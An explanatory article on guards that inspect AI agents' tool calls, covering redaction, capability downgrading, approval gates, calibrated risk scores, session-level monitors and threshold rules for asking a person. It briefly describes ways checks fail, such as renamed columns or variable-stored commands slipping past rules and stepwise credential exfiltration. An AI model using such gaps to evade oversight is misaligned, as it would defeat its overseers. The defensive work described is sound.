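# Escalating to human review near a risk threshold: redaction, capability downgrading and approval gates for AI agents

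## What can a safety system do besides allowing or refusing an action?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which let it read files, run commands, query a database or send an email. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, developers place software between the model and the tools to inspect each proposed action before it runs. The simplest software of this kind either allows the action or blocks it.

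A safety system can remove the dangerous part of an action, take tools or permissions away from the agent, or pass the work to a less capable model. It can also hold the action until a person approves it, which developers call escalation to human review. These options are useful because many actions should be neither allowed as they are nor refused outright. For example, a routine email may carry an attachment that its recipient should not see, and a command that tidies a folder may delete the only copy of a document.

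### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one proposed action with its arguments, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

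The model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software then accesses the file or the mail server. A guard is software that can inspect a proposed action before it runs and determine what happens to it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of an agent repairing a program's failing tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. A guard would inspect five tool calls in that session.

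*Agentao*, a software framework for running agents, includes a guard of this type, and *Agentao* (2026) expresses its decision as a function of four inputs:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

Here "prompt" means that the software asks the user. The formula includes the state because the same call can be acceptable at one moment and wrong at another. *LEANGUARD* (2026) deals with agents that issue refunds and change customers' accounts. A well-formed refund request may still not be allowed, for instance because the agent has already attempted the refund or nobody authorised it.

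A guard protects only against calls that pass through it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that a check on the user's input runs only for the first agent in a chain, and a check on the output only for the agent that gives the final answer. It therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. However, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the checks that developers attach to their own tools do not cover the built-in tools for operating a computer or running shell commands.

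### Permission limits, risk scores and errors

An agent's permission limit is the boundary of what someone has authorised it to do. The limit can come from a rule (such as a ban on changing files in a system folder), a budget or the user's instructions, and several of these usually apply at once. *Agentao* layers fixed safety checks, restrictions for the particular run, the user's rules and default settings so that a broad permission does not cancel a narrow prohibition. Even a dollar limit can be inexact. Anthropic's software compares spending with the cap only after each model response arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the price of that response.

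Some guards give each action a risk score from 0 to 1. The score is calibrated if actions with a score of 0.1 turn out bad about 10% of the time. An uncalibrated score can still rank actions by danger, but it can't be read as a probability. The guard in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) separates risk from confidence. It returns a risk level, from "none" to "critical", and a number from 0 to 1 for how certain the assessment is. A guard like this can rate a command as highly dangerous but with low confidence.

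Every guard makes two sorts of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Guard stops the action | Guard lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

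The guard misses 20 of the 100 harmful actions, a false negative rate of 20%. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 2%. Because harmful actions are rare in this example, even that 2% makes up most of what the guard stops: 198 of 278 actions, or 71%.

If a safety system can stop an action only by refusing it, each of those 198 errors blocks a piece of legitimate work. A milder response does less damage when it is mistaken. A needless question, for example, delays the task by a minute instead of possibly preventing it. However, some milder responses let part of a harmful action through.

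### The responses, from mildest to most severe

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to send the third-quarter customer report to the company's outside auditor. The agent can read files, edit spreadsheets and send email. It opens the report and finds sales totals on the first sheet and customers' names, home addresses and bank account numbers on the second. It then proposes emailing the whole file to the auditor.

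The manager authorised the recipient and the report. She said nothing about personal data and may not know that the file contains any. The attachment may still be appropriate, since an auditor sometimes has to check individual accounts.

A guard could execute the action and log it. The task finishes without delay and the company keeps a record, but logging doesn't prevent harm. The auditor would have the bank details within seconds, and the log would later show whose details they were. The "warn" verdict in Yang's guard is similar, because the action still runs, with a warning.

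Redaction means removing or masking part of an action's data so that the rest can go ahead. The auditor would receive the totals and a customer list with the names, addresses and account numbers blacked out. The action still serves its purpose unless that purpose depends on the missing data. If the auditor needs to match payments to accounts, the redacted file is useless to her, and she may have to ask again.

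A guard can also rewrite other arguments. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* shows developers how to change the destination of every file an agent writes so that it lands in an isolated folder. The tool's result then includes the new location, so the model has it when planning the next step. Whoever writes such a rule must know the safe version of the action in advance.

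Capability downgrading lets the work continue with fewer tools, narrower permissions or a weaker model. Unlike redaction, it also affects later actions. If the guard withdrew the email tool, the agent could still draft the message for the manager to send. Switching to a fallback model, the less capable model that answers when a request to a stronger one is flagged, would do little to reduce the risk from this email, since a weaker model can attach the same file. That switch suits cases where the danger comes from what the model knows or can work out.

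The guard can also return the action to the agent for revision. The call does not run, and the model receives an explanation in place of the tool's result. A sample guard in OpenAI's documentation checks for text that resembles a secret access key and, if it finds any, sends back an instruction to remove secrets before calling the tool. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent that receives such feedback can either give up the action and explain why, or propose a new call, which the guard then checks.

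In the example, the agent might build a new file from the first sheet alone and propose a second email. Revision uses the model's information about the task, which often includes more than the author of a rule could foresee. But it takes time, and the agent rather than the guard chooses the fix. A revised call can also satisfy the rule without fixing the problem. If the rule searches for a column headed "account number", a file without the heading passes with the numbers still in it. Retries also need a limit. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) sets one, after which the guard permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the attempts.

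Asking a person requires an approval gate, a point at which execution stops until someone accepts or rejects the action (how developers build such a gate is a subject of its own). The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) has three outcomes: execute, ask and refuse. It is to ask when an action may be reasonable but one of the following holds:

- a detail that matters for safety is missing
- the authority for the action is second-hand or unclear
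- the effect is large and irreversible
- the action covers protected data in bulk.

The email to the auditor meets at least the last two conditions, and arguably the one about unclear authority. The manager would see the proposed email, be told that it contains customers' bank details, and decide what to do. Asking her keeps every option open, including sending the original email unchanged, and it draws on knowledge that neither the guard nor the model has, such as what the audit covers. However, the work is delayed until she answers, and she has to consider the question carefully.

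The reviewer may also be unavailable. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed, which means withholding the action when the review times out or is unavailable. The guard itself can also fail, and systems handle this differently. Yang's guard is designed to send the action to review if one of its parts fails. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a checking script that crashes or times out generally does not block the tool call unless the developer has chosen that setting.

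Refusal blocks the call and provides no way to get it approved. The data stay where they are, and the agent can continue with any part of the task that does not need the email. Here the email was the whole task, so the agent would have to report that it could not finish. The manager might then attach the file herself, and the refusal would have delayed her without protecting anyone. In practice, refusal differs little from revision, because the agent is usually told that its call was denied. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

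The most severe response is to stop the session. This makes sense when the problem is the agent's whole course of action and blocking one call would only lead to the next. Yang gives the example of an agent that reads a file of credentials, encodes its contents and posts the result to an outside address. Each step looks harmless in isolation. Stopping the session loses all unfinished work and can leave tasks half done, such as a database with only some of its records updated. It would be disproportionate for the auditor's report, unless the agent had, say, repeatedly tried to send the file to an address unconnected with the audit.

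This order of severity is only approximate. Losing its email tool for the rest of the day may hinder an agent more than a single refusal would. A guard that uses a risk score needs thresholds to determine which response applies, and where to set them is a separate question.

Several checks may examine the same call and disagree. In Anthropic's system, denying the call overrides asking the user, which overrides allowing it. Yang's guard combines its rules with a language model's judgement and keeps the more severe of the two assessments. Under such a rule, an extra check can only make the outcome stricter, so it may catch more harmful actions but will probably stop more harmless ones too.

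### Before, during and after the action

A person can oversee an agent by approving an action before it runs, by watching the agent work and interrupting it if necessary, or by reading the log afterward. Only the first makes the agent wait for her.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for automatic checks. A check of the complete plan can reject it before any harm occurs, but it requires an agent that commits to a complete plan in advance. A run-time check examines each action shortly before the agent executes it, so it can still stop the email. It works for agents that plan as they go, but it cannot assess actions the agent has yet to propose. A check of the full record afterwards is useful for auditing and learning but cannot prevent harm in the task it examines.

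A manager who only watches the screen can prevent the agent's next action but not the current one, because by the time she reads that the agent is sending a file, the file has gone. The same limit applies to the checks that developers can attach to the events Anthropic lists. A check before a tool call can block it, but a check after the call can only send a message to the model, because the tool has already run. A check between steps can still halt the loop before the model's next turn.

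Automatic checks can also finish too late. OpenAI lets developers reduce delay by checking the user's input while the agent runs, but it warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the check flags a problem.

How much the timing of review matters depends on whether someone can undo the harm. Suppose an action has probability p of causing harm H, and a reviewer recognises a harmful action with probability d. If she reviews the action before it runs, the expected harm is pH(1 − d). If she reviews it afterwards and can reverse a fraction u of the harm, the expected harm is pH(1 − du).

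For an edit to a file with a complete version history, u is close to 1 if she looks soon enough, so reviewing the edit afterwards works almost as well as approving it beforehand, and doesn't hold up the agent. For the email, u is close to 0. With p = 0.1, H = €100,000 and d = 0.9, approving the email beforehand leaves an expected harm of €1,000, while reviewing it afterwards leaves the full €10,000, however carefully she reads the log.

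Yang contrasts such actions with ordinary text generation. A developer can discard a bad sentence from a model and generate another, but can't restore a deleted file or recall a secret from someone else's server in the same way. Designers can sometimes give an irreversible action a reversible first stage, for example by moving files to a recycle bin before deleting them. Similarly, a mail server could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. The manager could cancel the email containing the auditor's report during that time, but afterwards she could only ask the auditor to delete the file.

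## How does a system tell that an action is close to a limit?

Before a guard can choose between redacting an email, asking about it and refusing to send it, it has to work out how close sending the email would come to something the agent is not allowed to do. An action can be close to a limit in three ways, and each calls for a different response. A sum or count may be approaching a cap, the guard's score may fall near its threshold, or the action may be clear but the user's consent to it unclear.

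### Caps, scores and consent

A numerical cap is the easiest limit to check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on one purchase and $250 in one day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the single-purchase limit, but together they cost $270, which is $20 over the daily limit. To catch this, the guard has to keep a running total and add each proposed purchase to it before the agent pays. The guard doesn't need to judge whether the third purchase looks dangerous. It can block the purchase or ask whoever controls the budget for a higher limit.

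*RATION* (2026) distinguishes hard limits from softer thresholds on an agent's behaviour. The guard blocks any call that would break a hard limit and returns the rule that applies. It holds any call that would exceed a softer threshold and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies that threshold by 1.5 to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity. A threshold of 20 calls would rise to 30 after one interruption and 45 after two, more than double its original level.

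A score close to a guard's own threshold can instead reflect the guard's uncertainty. Suppose a guard stops every command with a risk score of 0.5 or more. It gives a score of 0.48 to a command to delete a folder called "build_old" because it cannot tell whether the folder holds leftover files or the only copy of someone's work. To find out, the guard can list the folder's contents, look for a backup or pass the case to a slower and more capable checker. Yang's guard applies 170 fixed rules first and can call a language model when the rules leave the case ambiguous. The guard in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has a separate verdict, "unknown", for cases where its record of earlier events is incomplete.

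The guard doesn't have the manager's consent to send the bank details in the email to the auditor, even if it has no doubt about the facts. Analyzing the file further won't provide that consent. Only the manager can decide, unless a written policy already covers the case. Authority is also separate from danger, since an agent can have clear authority for a dangerous action but not for a harmless one. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) treats actions outside an agent's permitted role separately from high-impact actions such as deletions and payments.

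A single risk score hides these differences. A reviewer who sees only "0.5" does not know whether to check the budget, open the folder or ask the user.

### What goes into a risk score

A risk score can reflect how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how sensitive the data are, where they are going and whether the action matches the user's request. The email to the auditor scores high on sensitivity and is irreversible. The auditor's address is a riskier destination than a folder inside the company, but less risky than an unknown address. The email only partly matches the manager's request.

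These factors interact, so adding them up can be misleading. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and the reversibility of what it has done (three levels). Twelve ordered rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five risk levels. An agent that has read credentials is at the "elevated" level. If it has also made an irreversible network request, the level is "violated", because the credentials may have left the system. Many legitimate tasks involve one of these steps, but few need both.

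How well an action matches the user's request is the hardest ingredient to measure. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on AgentHarm, a collection of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often require the same tools. They gave the guard the tools but not the text of the requests. Of the tasks it flagged, 50.8% were harmful, which is about what random flagging would achieve, since half of all the tasks were harmful.

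### Fixed rules, learned scores and calibration

A fixed rule ties a visible property of an action to a response, such as "block any command that deletes a system folder". An auditor can read it, and it gives the same answer every time. However, it covers only the cases its author foresaw. A rule that searches for the name of the delete command will miss it if an agent stores that name in a variable and calls the variable instead. Yang's guard therefore rewrites each command in several ways before applying its rules. On 300 scenarios that Yang wrote himself, it reached the right verdict in 95.0% of cases but the right risk level in only 73.7%. A guard that usually chooses the right response to an action may therefore still often rate its danger wrongly.

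A learned score starts from labelled examples of safe and unsafe actions. A training program finds how much weight each property should carry, and the result is a number rather than a yes or no. To see how far such a number can be from a calibrated one, suppose a guard has scored 1,000 past actions, and someone has since checked which were bad:

| Score | Actions | Bad actions the score implies | Actual bad actions | Actual share |
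|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 740 | 74 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 195 | 97.5 | 39 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65 | 58.5 | 45 | 69% |

The scores rank the actions correctly, since actions with higher scores are bad more often, but every score is too high. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual share of bad actions, weighted by the number of actions at each score. Here it is (54 + 58.5 + 13.5) / 1,000, or about 0.13.

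If the company wants a person to check every action with at least a 30% chance of being bad, a threshold of 0.3 on these scores would send her 260 actions. Because of the error, these would include 195 actions whose real chance of being bad is only 20%.

Platt scaling is a common correction. It converts each score to log-odds, multiplies the result by one constant and adds another, with both constants chosen to fit labelled cases:

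log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log(s / (1 − s)) + b

In this formula s is the raw score and p the corrected probability. With a = 1 and b = −1.39, the correction divides the odds by four. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 4, or 0.2. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.027 and 0.69, so all three now match the table. The threshold of 0.3 would send the reviewer 65 actions instead of 260. (Whether 30% is the right place for the line depends on the costs of asking and of missing a bad action, a subject of its own.)

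### How NEXUS combines rules with a score

NEXUS, the guard that Hossain and colleagues built, inspects a plan before the agent executes any of it. The plan lists each step with its tool, arguments, required permissions and estimated cost. It also marks steps that are irreversible or touch sensitive data.

Nine rules then check the plan. Six concern permissions, irreversible actions, sensitive data, network access, budget limits and suspicious patterns. The other three look for unclear changes to security settings, wildcards that may match too many files, and privileged actions that come from untrusted input. Each finding has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. An argument inspector adds findings by searching the arguments for credentials, sensitive file paths or database fields, and suspicious web addresses.

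Separately, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula turns into a number between 0 and 1) computes a risk score for the whole plan. Its nine features are:

- the number of steps
- the numbers of file, database and network steps, counted separately
- the number of different tool categories
- the total estimated cost
- whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something, as three yes-or-no features.

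Platt scaling reduced the score's expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013 on the test plans. NEXUS then goes through these conditions in order and applies the first that fits:

1. Two or more critical findings: block.
2. One critical finding: block if the score is at least 0.75, otherwise request confirmation from the user.
3. A high-severity finding: request confirmation.
4. A medium-severity finding: return the plan to the agent for revision.
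5. A score of at least 0.70 without any such finding: request confirmation.
6. Anything else: allow.

If the bank details in the auditor's file counted as one critical finding, the system would send the manager a question at a score of 0.6 and block the action at 0.8. The score can never override two critical findings, which keeps the strictest decisions easy to audit.

Hossain and colleagues generated 428 plans from nine templates and used 128 of them as a test set. NEXUS stopped 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. The rules alone made the same safe-or-unsafe decisions, so the score didn't improve detection. But the score raised the share of plans that got the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%, entirely by correctly moving 35 plans from confirmation to a block.

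Plans from templates are easier to classify than real ones, and the NEXUS paper describes results on template plans as upper bounds. On 200 harder cases, written without the vocabulary of its rules, NEXUS stopped 16 of 35 safe plans and allowed 23 of 165 unsafe ones. Choosing the right response seems harder than noticing that something is wrong. NEXUS never requested a revision, although that was the right response in 40 cases. It asked the user about 25 of those and allowed the other 15. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, chose the right response more often than NEXUS, but in only 55.5% of the cases. It needed about 1.2 seconds per decision, while NEXUS needed 0.2 milliseconds.

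Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The training, validation and test sets contain 300, 63 and 128 plans, which add up to 491 rather than 428, so some validation plans may also be in the test set. Hossain and colleagues credit the argument inspector with a large improvement in detecting access to sensitive data, yet in their comparison, overall detection was the same with and without it.

A calibrated score also depends on how common unsafe plans were in the calibration data. About 80% of the test plans were unsafe. If the calibration plans had the same mix, a score of 0.75 was below average and therefore slight evidence that a plan was safe. In a company where one plan in 100 is unsafe, and where safe and unsafe plans otherwise resemble those in the test, a plan with that score would have a less than 1% chance of being unsafe. A developer who adopts a calibrated score therefore has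 to recalibrate it on her own agents' actions.

### When harmless-looking steps add up

The guards described so far check one action or one plan at a time. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent whose user asks it to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves the data to a working file and emails the summary. Each step fits the task, but the email includes the raw customer data. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives a similar case, in which an agent copies out a set of records through many small queries, each of which it is allowed to run.

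A guard that examines only the current call cannot catch all such breaches, however well its developers train it. Two sessions can end with the same call, which is harmless after one history and harmful after the other. If the guard stops that call with probability q, its false positive rate on such pairs is q and its false negative rate is 1 − q. The two rates always add up to 100%, which is no better than chance. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) pairs each harmful session with a harmless one that has the same task and final action, and no single earlier step reveals the violation.

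Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested this on recorded runs. They had Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, carry out 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment and kept 72 of the 357 runs for testing. A language model that judged each step without memory detected 20 of the 38 runs with a violation and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe runs. When it also saw the three most recent actions, it detected 22 violations and flagged 16 safe runs. Their own monitor, which tracks the risk level across the whole session, detected 36 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and flagged four safe runs.

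This comparison is weaker than it looks because the type of task almost determined the outcome. All 100 research and communication runs contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every run of the first two types would have detected 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor, which had access to the type of task, did about as well. The labels also depend mostly on which tools the agent used and which files it opened, not on whether an email really contained private data, so a judge that correctly passed a cleaned-up email could be counted as missing a violation.

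Hossain and colleagues tested memory more directly by adding to NEXUS a record of the sensitive items a session has exposed, the permissions it has used, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total cost. In one test session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and sends the contents to an outside address. Without the record, NEXUS allows the last step as an ordinary network request. With the record, it flags the transmission because the session has already exposed a sensitive item. Across 120 sessions, adding the record raised detection of the decisive step from none of 95 to all 95, with no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions. Hossain and colleagues wrote these sessions themselves, with the patterns that the record covers in mind, so the perfect result is unlikely to carry over to real use. The result without the record is still informative because the rules were otherwise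 the same.

The record's contents also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a guard that tracks which earlier data went into each file, so it can identify a summary as derived from raw invoices even if the summary's name and text do not show this. When a breach depends on where the data came from, highlighting a message's recipient does not give the approver enough information.

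Developers must also decide how long a guard should keep counting a risky event. In its test configuration, the guard in *ClawSentry* (2026) counts high-risk events from the last 300 seconds, so it does not count two risky steps together if they are ten minutes apart. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor has no such time limit. Once an agent has read credentials, its level for data exposure stays at the maximum, even if the rest of the session has nothing to do with them. Their model also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs for long enough, but this follows from how they define the risk levels, and nearly half of their recorded runs ended without a violation.

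### Predicting several steps ahead

A guard that tracks a session's history can also estimate the chance of a later violation. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, an agent at the "mild" risk level had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step. If that chance stayed the same for five steps, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Their model, which accounts for moves between risk levels, gives 46.3%. An early warning leaves time to ask a person before the agent does anything irreversible, but it also interrupts some sessions that would have ended without a violation.

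*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict the situation after each proposed action. The network's inputs are the user's instruction, the agent's latest observation, the proposed action and a compact summary of the session so far. It also produces two scores, one for immediate harm and one for harm that is building up. In training, the target for the second score is 0.26 three steps before the harmful step, about 0.51 two steps before and 1 at the step just before.

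The guard averages the second score over recent steps in two ways and combines the averages with the score for immediate harm. Without its weights, the formula for three signals is S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). Signals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.66, so several weak signals together can trigger a response. DreamGuard blocks the action if the score for immediate harm reaches its threshold, holds it if S reaches another threshold, and otherwise lets it pass.

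Lin and colleagues derive both thresholds from safe sessions. They record the highest score in each session, sort these values and choose one that few sessions exceed. With 99 safe sessions and a 5% tolerance for false alarms, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest value. This works only if later sessions resemble the ones used for calibration.

The results depend heavily on that condition. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on Dhodapkar and Pishori's tasks. On other runs from the same collection, it intervened before the harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe sessions, an average of 3.63 steps early, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Because the network receives the user's instruction as input, it may also have learned which types of task usually end in a violation. With the same thresholds, false alarms rose to 29.4% on AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter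 hostile instructions in the data they process. On ASSE-Security, a collection of security cases, DreamGuard intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe sessions. The average lead times for these two tests are below one step, which is inconsistent with the paper's definition because it counts only interventions at least one step early.

One example in the paper also raises doubts about what counts as harm. An agent updating a software component reads several files, runs some searches and then contacts the public index of Python packages. That last step is labeled "hazard", and DreamGuard holds it with a score of 0.921. Many programmers would consider the request routine. The score was 0.007 one step earlier, so DreamGuard gave no advance warning here.

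Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard live on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with simulated tools. With DreamGuard, the share of unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 18.75% to 72.92%, while the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. The test had only 100 cases, but it was closer to real use than tests on recorded sessions because the guard's decisions affected what the agent did next.

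*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded runs to predict whether an agent will reach an unsafe situation. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the paper's example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded moves from one combination, a probability of 16.85%. The guard uses these probabilities to compute how likely the robot is to never reach an unsafe combination, such as a stove left on for too long with nobody in the kitchen. It intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

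Wang and colleagues report their longest warning times from a driving simulator. The software that drove the car combined neural networks with hand-written control logic and did not use a language model, so these results provide little evidence about agents that send emails or edit files. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. At 0.5 the false alarm rate was 75%. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

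In the household test, the language model GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot. Without a guard, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.38% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the robot at the strictest threshold, 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.60%, but task completion fell to 10.42%. Wang and colleagues learned each of ProbGuard's prediction models from 30 runs, fewer than their analysis requires for a formal guarantee, so the predicted probabilities are rough.

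A milder response at the same threshold was to add a warning to the prompt so that the model could change its plan. With the warning, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and 47.74% of tasks were completed. Stopping the robot instead required lowering the threshold to 0.3 to reach a similar completion rate, and 29.17% of runs were then unsafe.

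## Where should the lines between acting, asking and refusing be drawn?

A guard's calibrated score is the probability that an action will cause harm. Whether a 1% chance is low enough to go ahead depends on how bad it would be to wrongly allow or wrongly block the action, and on the delay and effort of asking a person.

### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss from executing a harmful action, B the loss from refusing a harmless one and c the cost of asking a person. Suppose first that the reviewer is perfect, so she rejects every harmful action and approves every harmless one. The average loss from each response is then:

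- execute: pL
- refuse: (1 − p)B
- ask: c

Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when pL < c, which means p < c/L. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p)B < c, which means p > 1 − c/B. The guard should ask when p is between these two values, a range called the review band.

If L = €10,000, B = €50 and c = €2, the guard should execute an action when its risk is below 0.0002 (0.02%) and refuse it when the risk is above 0.96 (96%). These costs are illustrative, although €2 is the cost of two minutes of a reviewer's time at €60 an hour. For an action with a 1% chance of harm, executing costs €100 on average, refusing costs €49.50 and asking costs €2.

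The band is this wide because a question costs so little compared with either mistake. If nobody were available to ask, the guard could only execute or refuse, and the two would cost the same on average at p = B/(B + L), about 0.5% here. At that risk, either choice costs €49.75 on average, so a question that cost more than this would never be worth asking.

The lower line, c/L, falls as the possible loss grows. A wrong edit to a file with a complete version history might cost only €20 to fix, which makes c/L 0.1. The guard should then make the edit without asking, even if there is a 9% chance that it is wrong. A guard that applies one probability threshold to every action will therefore ask too often when the possible loss is small or too rarely when it is large.

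A threshold of 0.02% is also hard to apply, however the guard estimates p. To be 95% confident that a type of action is harmful less often than that, a company would need about 15,000 past cases, none of them harmful.

### Chow's rule

The rule is older than AI agents by half a century. Chow worked it out for pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs into classes and may decline to classify a doubtful one. His work of 1970 is the usual reference for this "reject option", though *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the solution back to a paper of his from 1957. ("Reject" here means that the program declines to decide, which for a guard corresponds to asking rather than refusing.)

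*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the thresholds for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the program answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and otherwise declines. These are the thresholds derived above with L and B both equal to 1. With c = 0.2, the program answers "yes" above 0.8, so it gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. A guard therefore needs to determine only which side of each line an action falls on, not its exact probability, so errors in its score matter most close to the lines.

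Later work on "three-way decisions" assigns each of the three responses one loss for harmful cases and another for harmless cases. This matters for agents because asking about a harmful action can lead to a much larger loss than asking about a harmless one, if the reviewer may wrongly approve the harmful one.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls "impossible in practice". According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the estimated probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class gives a better balance between errors and abstentions than Chow's rule. By analogy, a guard that overestimates the danger of shell commands and underestimates that of emails would need a different threshold for each.

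The costs can be as hard to state as the probabilities. Few companies could say what a leak of customers' bank details would cost them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses an alternative in which the designer sets a maximum error rate for the cases the program decides itself, and the program decides as many cases as it can within that limit. A company might require that at most one in 5,000 of the actions an agent takes without asking turns out to be harmful. The company then doesn't have to put a price on a leak, but choosing one in 5,000 rather than one in 500 still reflects a view of how bad a leak would be.

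### When the reviewer misses harmful actions

Suppose now that the reviewer catches only a fraction h of the harmful actions she sees, and still never rejects a harmless one. Asking then costs c plus the average loss from the harmful actions she approves:

ask: c + p(1 − h)L

Comparing this with pL and with (1 − p)B gives the new limits of the review band:

c/(hL) < p < (B − c)/(B + (1 − h)L)

The table below shows how the band changes with the same illustrative costs. The last column gives the average saving from asking, minus the €2 cost of asking, at the break-even risk of 0.5%, where asking helps most.

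| Harmful actions caught | Ask above | Refuse above | Largest saving per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020% | 96% | €47.75 |
| 99% | 0.020% | 32% | €47.25 |
| 90% | 0.022% | 4.6% | €42.78 |
| 50% | 0.040% | 0.95% | €22.88 |
| 13.6% | 0.15% | 0.55% | €4.77 |
| 4% | no band | no band | none |

When reviewers make mistakes, the line between asking and refusing is the first to move, and it drops a long way. A reviewer who misses one harmful action in ten is still very useful at a risk of 0.5%. But if half of the actions she reviews are harmful, her mistakes cost an average of €500 per action, while refusing them all would cost €25 per action. The guard should therefore refuse any action with a risk above 4.6%, although it would ask about almost all of these actions if the reviewer were perfect.

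The lower line rises because each question now prevents less harm. With h = 0.136, the catch rate that one experiment measured in human reviewers, the band runs only from about 0.0015 to 0.0055. Executing an action with a 0.1% chance of harm costs €10 on average. A perfect reviewer would reduce that to €2, but one with h = 0.136 would raise it to €10.64, because the reviewer's time costs more than the harm it prevents.

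The guard should therefore ask a weak reviewer less often, and execute and refuse more actions without her. When her catch rate h falls to c(B + L)/(BL), about 0.04 here, the two lines meet at the break-even risk and the band between them vanishes. Below that catch rate, asking is never worth €2, however uncertain the guard is.

The band narrows further if the reviewer also rejects some harmless actions. If she catches 13.6% of the harmful actions and rejects 5% of the harmless ones, the band runs from 0.33% to 0.52%. Few guards produce scores precise enough to place an action inside a range that small.

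The calculation assumes that refusing a harmful action has no downside and that the reviewer's catch rate is the same for every action. The second assumption is wrong. The manager in the auditor's report example knows what the audit covers, so she may well notice that the bank details don't belong in the email, but she might approve a harmful shell command because she doesn't understand it.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) developed learning to defer, a method for this situation. A program that follows Chow's rule incurs the same penalty each time it declines to decide. Madras and colleagues replaced that constant with the reviewer's loss on the case, so the program passes a case on only if her expected loss is lower than its own. They showed that the older method is the special case in which she performs equally well on all decisions.

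One example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would pass all of these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide. It should also pass on more cases of an illness the doctor knows well, even if it is fairly confident.

Suppose an agent proposes a payment and a shell command, each with a 1% chance of harm, and the costs are the same as before. The reviewer catches 90% of harmful payments but only 5% of harmful shell commands. Asking about the payment costs €12 on average and refusing it costs €49.50, so the guard should ask. Refusing the command also costs €49.50, but asking about it costs €97, so the guard should refuse it, even though the two actions are equally likely to cause harm.

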